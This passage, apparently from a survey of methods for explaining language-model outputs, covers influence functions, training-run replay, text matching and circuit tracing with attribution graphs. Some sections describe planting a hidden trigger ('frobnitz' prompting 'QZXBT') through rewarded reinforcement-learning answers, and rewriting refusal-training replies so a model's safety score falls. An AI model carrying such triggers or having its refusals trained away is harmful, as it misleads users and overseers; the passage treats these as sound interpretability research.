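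A model's training history can also shed light on a single output. Kang et al. (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, measure how often a model gets a training question right before it starts to reproduce the solution it was trained on. This measure also indicates whether a particular answer is likely to stay correct if the question is reworded. Two correct answers that look equally good in the finished model can therefore differ in a way that shows only in earlier checkpoints.

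### The wiring and the trigger

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which helps to relate the two questions. When a room cools, a thermostat turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and it explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The structuring cause is whatever connected the thermostat to the furnace, such as an electrician's work. It explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace instead of, for example, ringing a bell.

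Training shapes how a language model responds to prompts, so it is the structuring cause of the model's behaviour. The prompt is the triggering cause. "Why did the model develop this behaviour?" is a question about the structuring cause. "Why did the model do X on input Y?" could be about either. It is about the triggering cause if the contrast is with the same model's answer to another prompt, and about the structuring cause if the contrast is with another model's answer to the same prompt.

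Some causes are hard to classify as either a trigger or part of the model's wiring. A system prompt that says "Answer in French" changes no weights, but it determines how the model responds to every question that follows, much as wiring would. The random number used in sampling is closer to a trigger, although it isn't part of the prompt.

Dretske thought that when an animal learns to respond to a sign, an internal state comes to control its movements because of what that state indicates. Something similar may happen when training updates strengthen a component because it tracked a useful feature of the text. But this would explain how the component came to be there, and it may have stopped mattering since, like the tailbone in Saphra's analogy.

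### Choosing a model or changing one

People often compare training to natural selection, which raises an objection from the philosophy of biology. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can, since he could already do so before he took the test. Sober argues that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of individuals with opposable thumbs, but not why any particular individual has them.

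Karen Neander disagreed in papers published from 1988 onwards. She argued that selection is cumulative because spreading one part of a complex trait through a population makes a further mutation more likely to occur in an individual that already has that part. Selection therefore helps to explain how the complete trait came to exist, as well as how it spread. Defenders of Sober's view reply that this still doesn't explain why a given individual has the trait. Without the earlier selection, different ancestors would have had different offspring, and that individual would probably never have been born.

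Gradient descent alters one model rather than choosing among many finished ones, so it is more like teaching Sam to read than like the admission test. Training can therefore explain why this model flatters, and not only why flattering models are common. In the one-layer example, the network gave Sydney a probability of 0.26 as the capital with the sentence about the largest city, and the same network would have given it 0.2 without that sentence.

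Even if a network with new weights counts as a new model, so that training replaces one model with another, the software computes each set of weights by slightly changing the previous set, and earlier updates affect what later ones can do. This is the cumulative process that Neander describes, but without a population. Sober's argument is compatible with this process explaining why the network with the final weights responds as it does.

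Sober's argument does apply when developers train several models and release the one with the best score. Their choice explains why the public got a model that scores well, but not why that particular model scores well. Explaining that requires describing what happened during its own training.

Reinforcement learning combines the two processes. The reward acts like the admission test by favouring some sampled answers over others, and the update then changes the model that produced them. Suppose an assistant samples sixteen comments on a poem and the most flattering one gets the highest reward. The reward helps to explain why the assistant flatters the next poet, but not why it produced that comment, because the assistant wrote it before anyone scored it.

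## Tracing an output to training examples

A poet who gets a flattering reply about a bad poem might ask which training examples were responsible. Training-data attribution starts from the reply and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Learning dynamics works in the opposite direction, from training examples to responses.

Researchers usually say that a training example contributed to a response if the response would have been different without it. Retraining the model without the example would show whether it did. Testing every example this way would take a separate training run for each one, so researchers try to estimate the result without retraining.

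Methods for tracing an output to training examples usually estimate a probability or a loss, not the text itself. In the Australia example, Sydney's logit was 1 lower than Canberra's, but its sampling noise was 1.5 higher, so the model answered "Sydney" by a margin of 0.5. Suppose that leaving out one web page would have lowered the log-odds of Sydney against Canberra by 0.02. With the same noise, the model would still have answered "Sydney". If such effects add up, leaving out 30 similar pages would have lowered the log-odds by 0.6 and changed the answer to "Canberra".

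### Leaving out one number

A simple example is a model consisting of one number, chosen to minimize its average squared distance from the training data 1, 1, 1 and 5. The best value is the mean, 2. Without the 5, the mean would be 1, so removing the 5 changes the model by −1.

An influence function estimates this change from what happens when one example gets slightly more or less weight. If the 5 has weight $w$ and the other numbers have weight 1, the best value is

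$$\theta(w) = \frac{3 + 5w}{3 + w}$$

The slope of this function is $12/(3+w)^2$, which is 0.75 at the ordinary weight of 1. A first-order estimate treats the slope as constant down to a weight of 0, so it gives a change of −0.75 instead of −1. The slope actually rises to 1.33 as the weight falls to 0, because the total weight shrinks and each remaining bit of weight counts for more.

The error is much smaller when each example is a small part of the data. With 300 ones and 100 fives, removing a single 5 changes the mean by −0.00752, and the estimate is −0.0075. But if we remove all 100 fives, their estimates again add up to −0.75, while the true change is again −1.

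The same method works for any model whose training ends at a minimum of its loss. Let $\ell(z_j, \theta)$ be the loss on training example $z_j$, and give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the minimum, the gradient of the total is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(z_j, \theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ changes slightly, $\theta$ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, starting from $\epsilon = 0$, gives

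$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

$H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. For any quantity $f$ that we want to explain, the estimated change is then

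$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

For the mean, let the loss be half the squared distance and $f$ be $\theta$. The gradient for the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3, and $H$ and $\nabla f$ are both 1, so the result is −3/4.

Like the similarity term in learning dynamics, this formula multiplies two gradients. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the rest of the training data. If many other examples constrain a weight, the loss curves sharply along that weight, so removing one example hardly changes the weight's value.

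A training example's influence also depends on the choice of $f$. For example, a travel guide might make the model more likely to name any Australian city, raising the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" by the same factor. The guide would then have a positive influence on the probability of "Sydney" but none on the log-odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra", so it would not explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

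### Why neural networks are harder

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces influence functions to work in robust statistics in the 1970s, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards.

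If the loss is flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse, because nothing determines how far the weights would move in that direction. The standard fixes alter $H$ to make it invertible. However, earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite found that with these fixes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret their influence scores as how strongly the trained model responds to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of retraining.

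$H$ is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. The crudest approximation leaves out $H$ and just compares gradients. Another, K-FAC, replaces the part of $H$ for each layer with a product of two much smaller matrices.

Roger Grosse and colleagues first used an approximation of this kind on large language models in 2023. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of that work, the influential examples mostly shared surface features with the output rather than its meaning, but they became more abstract in larger models. If this trend continues, reading the influential examples will be a poor way to check them, because a passage may have shaped the output without sharing its words or topic.

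### The average run and the actual run

Because training involves chance, "without this example" can mean two things. It can refer to how models would behave on average if developers left the example out, reshuffled the data and trained again, or to how this particular model would have behaved if everything else about its training had stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the two, and that data from late in training has a larger influence on the finished model.

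The order of the data can make a large difference even with four numbers. For example, a learner could start at 0 and move halfway towards each of the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, taken in some order. Without the 5, it would always end at 0.875.

| Position of the 5 | Final value | Change if we leave out the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 | −0.31 |
| Second | 1.44 | −0.56 |
| Third | 1.94 | −1.06 |
| Last | 2.94 | −2.06 |

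The average change over the four positions is −1. That is the right figure for deciding whether to include the 5 in future training runs with random order. But if a particular learner saw the 5 last, the 5 is responsible for 2.06 of its final value of 2.94.

This is like the distinction between drawing new sampling noise and reusing the original noise, except that here the noise is in the training run.

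Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the difference as a split in the prediction error. Let $f$ be the result of training on the altered data, and let $\hat{f}$ be a prediction that depends only on the data. Averaged over the chance elements of training, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

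The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is zero if the prediction equals the average result. The second is the irreducible error, which measures how much the results vary from run to run.

Suppose we remove one of the 1s from the halfway learner's data. The learner then ends at 1.375, 1.875 or 2.875, depending on where the 5 comes, with an average of 2.04. If we predict 2.33, the mean of the remaining numbers, the reducible error is 0.09 and the irreducible error is 0.39. A better prediction could remove the 0.09, but removing the 0.39 would require knowing the order.

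Real models can vary just as much. The 100 copies of BERT that generalised so differently had all trained on the same examples. No method that uses only the training data could predict which copies would do well.

### Replaying the run

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the model's starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, which makes the irreducible error zero. They call this single-model data attribution. Each training example again has an adjustable weight, which multiplies its loss whenever the example comes up. The training run is then one long calculation that turns these example weights into a model and its output.

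MAGIC calculates the slope of the output with respect to each example's weight by working backwards through the training run. For each update, it calculates how a slightly different weight on an example would have changed that update, and how that change would have carried through to the final output. The example's influence is the sum of these effects over all updates. MAGIC can calculate this sum because it recovers the model's actual state at every step, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. For the halfway learner, it gives exactly −2.06 if the 5 came last and −0.31 if it came first.

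To test MAGIC on real networks, the team removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained, and measured the loss on a test example. They repeated this with different random subsets and compared the measured losses with MAGIC's predictions. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, while the older methods' predictions were not the right order of magnitude.

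These are the best results so far on how a particular model depends on its training data. But the team removed random subsets, and someone trying to explain "Sydney" would rather know the effect of removing a small set of relevant documents. The predictions also got worse as the team removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the slope changes with the amount removed, as it did for the mean. The Gemma experiment started from the pretrained model, so it could trace answers only to fine-tuning examples.

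Tracing one output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, that meant 15 minutes on one processor. For a large language model, tracing a single answer back through pretraining would take several times as much computation as the pretraining did. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace many outputs with less computation, though it doesn't help a user who has only one answer to explain. One replay can measure a weighted combination of several outputs, and a limited number of these replays is enough to approximate the influences on all of them.

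MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that one can often construct a smooth version, but then the results describe a model trained with that version. Another workaround is to use the model after its first few hundred updates as the starting point, but then the earlier data gets no score.

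### Whether influential examples contain the relevant fact

Most work on language models uses methods that need less computation than MAGIC, so it matters whether the examples they select are relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a grammatical construction or a set of facts and removed every training sentence that contained it, as far as software could identify them. They then trained one model on the full data and another on what was left, and tested only on questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should have made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

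The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential training sentences contained the right construction. The figure was at most 30 per cent for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35 per cent for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The two models in each pair were trained on their data in different orders, so they may have differed on some questions by chance.

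Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, might help a model learn to prefer "himself" to "herself" after "the boy". When the team looked at facts in the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

The retraining results suggest that models often don't need sentences with both names in a fact to learn it, so a sentence that mentions only Paris may help explain why a model names Paris as the capital of France. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in its training text. The model that never saw the sentences with both names failed on only 261 of those.

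Removing data about one city can also change the answer to a question about another. The full model failed to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, while the model trained on the filtered text got it right. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is because the filtered text lacked sentences about Warsaw, so Warsaw was no longer a competing answer. Similarly, text that never mentions capitals might have changed the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney.

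Dai and colleagues tested this kind of indirect evidence by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5 per cent of the training text, and trained a new model with the same starting weights and data order. For all 15 phenomena and all five models they started from, accuracy on new test sentences fell more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found generally useful sentences.

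This is good evidence that influence scores can identify text that matters, at least in models with 67 million weights. But it concerns the combined effect of 60,000 sentences on a tendency. It doesn't show that the highest-ranked sentence noticeably affected a particular answer.

### Facts that appear many times

Influence functions are less accurate when many training documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. TRAK, a widely used gradient method, recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when each appeared in 50.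 EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

Redundancy could justify low scores for documents that state a fact, but it doesn't explain why the methods often ranked documents about other facts higher. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model would probably have learned it without any one of them, so each made little difference. Documents about other facts should have made even less difference.

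Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. The right side is $1 - p$ times the gradient of the token's negative log-odds against all other tokens. When the token's probability $p$ is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute little to a document's score, and less relevant tokens outweigh them. In one case, switching to log-odds moved the correct document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. Using log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

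These documents may have made the model confident by the end of training. When the model first trained on the tokens, $p$ was low and the updates were large. Methods that use only the final checkpoint miss these early updates, whereas a replay of the run would include them.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

If influence scores correctly identify the training examples behind a model's behaviour, removing the examples with high scores should change that behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models of up to 7 billion weights. The behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer questions nobody can answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. The team ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, then selected the 2.5 per cent that should most encourage it, which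 they called "helpful", and the 2.5 per cent that should most discourage it, which they called "harmful".

Deleting these examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. The team then kept the questions but rewrote the replies. The model abstained more often when the new replies were abstentions and less often when they were answers. These effects were much larger than those of rewriting the same number of random examples.

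The same pattern appeared in a single model's refusals of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.937 on the WildGuard safety test, where higher is better. The table shows the model's scores after each change.

| Change | "Helpful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Double the weight | 0.924 | 0.935 |
| Rewrite replies to comply | 0.514 | 0.677 |

Influence functions imply that deleting the helpful examples should have lowered the score and doubling their weight should have raised it. The opposite happened in both cases. On several other safety tests, deleting the helpful examples did lower the score, but deleting random examples lowered it more.

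Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, which is useful to a developer who wants to change a model. But someone explaining a refusal wants to know what effect the original replies had. Rewriting them doesn't show this, because a rewritten reply might change the model's behaviour even if the original had no effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who also removed about 2.5 per cent of the data. This may be because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the remaining text was the only other source of grammar. The models in the abstention study were already pretrained, so they may have used text that the team never scored to learn when to abstain.

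### Whether methods agree

Different attribution methods can also trace the same output to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Some compare gradients, some compare the model's internal activity, some use a separate model to compare the meanings of texts, and some compare only the words in the texts.

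For each output, the researchers took pairs of training documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 per cent only when one method was based on words and the other on meaning. The complete rankings from gradient methods were almost unrelated to those from meaning-based methods.

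The researchers didn't retrain any models without the selected documents, so their study can't show which family is right. But it means a list of influential documents from one method is weak evidence by itself. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

### Examples that the model wrote itself

Reinforcement learning complicates tracing further because the training examples are answers that the model generated. Nautiyal (2026, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*) planted a behaviour with a known cause to test whether gradient methods could find that cause. A model with 1.5 billion weights was meant to learn to say "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Brief supervised training introduced the link. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning updates, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward.

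The gradient methods picked out the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But when Nautiyal ranked the updates by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, the ranking reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best of the other methods on two of the three seeds.

This is because the model learns only from prompts whose answers earn different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so updates that involved it tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the updates in which the model learned something, but not the answers that led it to say "QZXBT". When Nautiyal considered only those updates, every method did about as well as chance.

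Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. On one checkpoint, a gradient method distinguished answers with the behaviour from those without it at a rate of 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh sample of answers from the same checkpoint, the rate was 0.526.

Despite the failure, there probably was a cause to find. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the model say "QZXBT" 15 to 35 percentage points less often, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. Still, this is a single-author preprint about one small model and an artificial behaviour. The main lesson is that researchers studying more natural cases, including those trying to trace emergent misalignment to training data, should trust a method only if it beats a ranking by gradient size.

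### Finding the same words

Text matching searches the training data for the output's words, without using gradients. The tool OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of text that appear word for word in both the output and the training data. Barez and colleagues classify it as "verbatim data attribution", separately from gradient-based methods.

Anyone with the training data can check a match of this kind without approximating a Hessian. If a model's poem shares 60 consecutive words with a poem in its training data, coincidence is very unlikely, and the model probably memorised them. Looser matching can also work well. BM25 is a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. In the experiments with invented facts, where each fact had distinctive words, BM25 found the right documents much more reliably than most gradient methods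 did.

But a match shows only where the words occur. The model may have learned the same thing from other documents, in which case it would have given the same answer without the matching ones. A short, common phrase would also appear in text the model never trained on. Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest for each grammatical phenomenon. Accuracy fell less than when they removed the sentences with the highest influence scores, even though those sentences had only about half as much word overlap.

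In the one-layer network from the discussion of learning dynamics, training on "The largest city in Australia is Sydney" made the network more likely to name Sydney as the capital, and training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" made it less likely. The output "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares three consecutive words with the sentence that made it more likely and five with the sentence that made it less likely.

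## Tracing an output through the model's internal computation

The training examples behind an answer can explain how a model's weights came to make that answer likely, but not how the model used those weights to produce it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied this second question using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which their Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might just have learned to say "Austin" when "capital" and "Dallas" occur together. Both methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from the output which one the model used.

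### What a mechanistic explanation claims

To explain "Austin" mechanistically is to claim that certain parts of the network, connected in a certain way, produced the answer, and that changing those parts would change it. Millière and Buckner think this offers more than a redescription of the behaviour or a law that covers it, because it shows where someone could intervene to change the result. Their example is a mechanical clock, which one can open and watch at work. Someone who knows only that the hour hand goes round twice a day can predict its position but can't repair the clock.

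The contrast with laws is less sharp than the clock example suggests, because a developer can use the softmax formula to change a model's answers by lowering the temperature. But this happens after the network has finished computing and works the same way whatever the prompt is about, whereas if the model uses an intermediate Texas step, changing that step to another state should change "Austin" to that state's capital.

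Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information off a network's internal activity, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. Similarly, a probe might find "Texas" in a model that ignores the state when it picks an answer.

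Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. The explanations must be model-level, concerning the network and not the sampling software around it, and ontic, referring to things that really exist in the network. They must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output, and falsifiable, so that an experiment could show them wrong.

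They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations (the numbers its parts compute) at each layer. A list that pairs each city with a state capital could be behaviourally faithful to Claude on every question of this kind, but it is not explanatorily faithful if Claude looks up the state first.

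Not everyone uses "mechanistic" this strictly. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word, the loosest covering all AI interpretability research. Under the strictest definition it discusses, an explanation must give the complete causal pathway from input to output, which most early work doesn't do. For example, one well-known finding is that some attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what followed earlier A's. A complete explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it uses the heads' output to make a prediction.

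### Copying a state from one run into another

The basic experiment is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For the Dallas prompt, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record the log-odds of "Austin" against "Sacramento".
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and store all the activations.
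3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite the activations of one component with those from the Oakland run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the log-odds have moved towards their value in the Oakland run.

Suppose the log-odds are 5 for Dallas and −5 for Oakland. If patching one component lowers them to −3, that component accounts for 8 of the 10 points between the two runs:

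$$\frac{5 - (-3)}{5 - (-5)} = 0.8$$

If patching another component lowers them only to 4.9, its share is 0.01.

The result of patching depends on the second prompt, which serves as Lipton's contrast. Oakland and Dallas are in different states, so patching between them finds the parts that carry the city or the state. This explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". If the second prompt were instead "the largest city in the state containing Dallas", to which the answer is "Houston", both prompts would involve Texas. Patching the parts that represent Texas would then have little effect, and the parts that respond to "capital" would stand out. That comparison would explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Houston".

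Patching can miss a cause when the model has two ways of reaching an answer. If a Texas step and a direct association between Dallas and Austin are each enough to produce "Austin", patching either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, even though both were active.

It is also slow, because every component needs its own run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, and at least 229,000 neurons in the MLP blocks. It used approximations that score every component at once. One multiplies the difference between a component's activations in the two runs by the gradient of the answer's score, averaged over several points between the two inputs. The highest-scoring components form the circuit for that prompt.

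### Features and the replacement model

Identifying a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks reveals little about what each component does, because each is involved in many unrelated tasks. Most individual neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

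Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the running total that enters layer $\ell$ at some token. The features of that layer have activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

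where JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and turns any other into zero. The transcoder estimates each MLP block's output by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalises both errors in this estimate and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, and they sometimes get the label wrong. From such passages alone, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

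Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so to study one prompt, the team adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The team also freezes the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on each of the others) at their values in the original run.

With these adjustments, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is its activation times a weight:

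$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contribute to one another, from the prompt to the output. In an example with invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 2.4 from Texas features, 1.2 from features for saying a capital, 0.5 directly from Dallas features and 0.4 from error nodes. More than half of its total input of 4.5 then comes from Texas. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these contributions, so the team removes those that matter least. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

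### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such a graph for the Dallas prompt and grouped features with related meanings. Dallas features activated Texas features, and features for "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital then activated features for saying "Austin". A direct route also ran from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step method and the shortcut.

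The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. They had settled the labels and groups before seeing the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

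They then ran the Oakland prompt to find the features that represent California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step. If the model had relied on the shortcut alone, this change should have made no difference, since the prompt still said "Dallas".

Other swaps worked too, though some needed a stronger intervention, and in these cases the inserted features didn't represent a US state. A change that works only at an unnatural strength is weaker evidence about the ordinary computation. Some agreement between graph and experiment is also guaranteed, because the team holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and certain effects before that layer must therefore match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's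 answer.

The method can also find steps involving words the model hasn't written yet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but doing this at any other position had no effect. The model may have chosen "starving" because the line was going to end in "rabbit", which we would miss if we explained "rabbit" only as a likely word after "starving". The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

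*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical case from the same study. The prompt described a pregnant woman with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache and nausea, and asked for one further symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication. When researchers suppressed the model's preeclampsia features, its first suggestion became decreased appetite, which points to a disorder of the bile ducts. The answer evidently depended on an unstated diagnosis and not just on which symptoms often appear together in medical text, which explains the suggestion whether or not we call it understanding.

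### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model computed. The Dallas example is therefore evidence that a model can work this way, but it doesn't show how often an output has such a simple explanation.

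Without the adjustments for a particular prompt, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a small 18-layer model, and its most probable token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Adding this error back makes the outputs match exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the graph is accurate.

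Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt instead of at an error node. If every node gets 20 per cent of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, but only $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, of the influence along a three-step path starts at the prompt. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

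Cross-layer transcoders improve the replacement score partly by shortening the paths, which can hide what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into a single early step. If the original model builds up its answer gradually, the cross-layer graph shows that process less accurately, despite its higher score.

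The team also compared the effects of changing features in the original model and in the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. So a graph is more reliable for a single link, such as Dallas to Texas, than for the combined effect of many links.

The method fails on some prompts because it freezes attention. When Claude picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Further experiments found features that affect the answer and seem to mark the correct option, but the team could only guess how they lead the model to "B". In another case, Claude refused an oddly spelled request for malicious code, and error nodes made up nearly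 all of the graph at the words of the request. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on one feature switching another off.

### Work since the first graphs

Several groups report better scores in 2026, on different models and prompts. The open library *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a new way of deciding which features may be active. Averaged over 100 prompts, its replacement score is 0.617 and its completeness is 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 when each layer has a fixed quota. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens. That is far above 50 per cent, but the prompts came from a narrow set of memory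 tasks, and nobody had filtered out the easy ones.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions what such scores mean. A transcoder can reproduce each MLP block's output well and still be a poor substitute for the whole model. The paper also argues, in its subtitle, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the extra work of training a transcoder has little benefit.

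A different method doesn't need a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an internal state would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the state $h_\ell$ at one position would change the final layer's state at that position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

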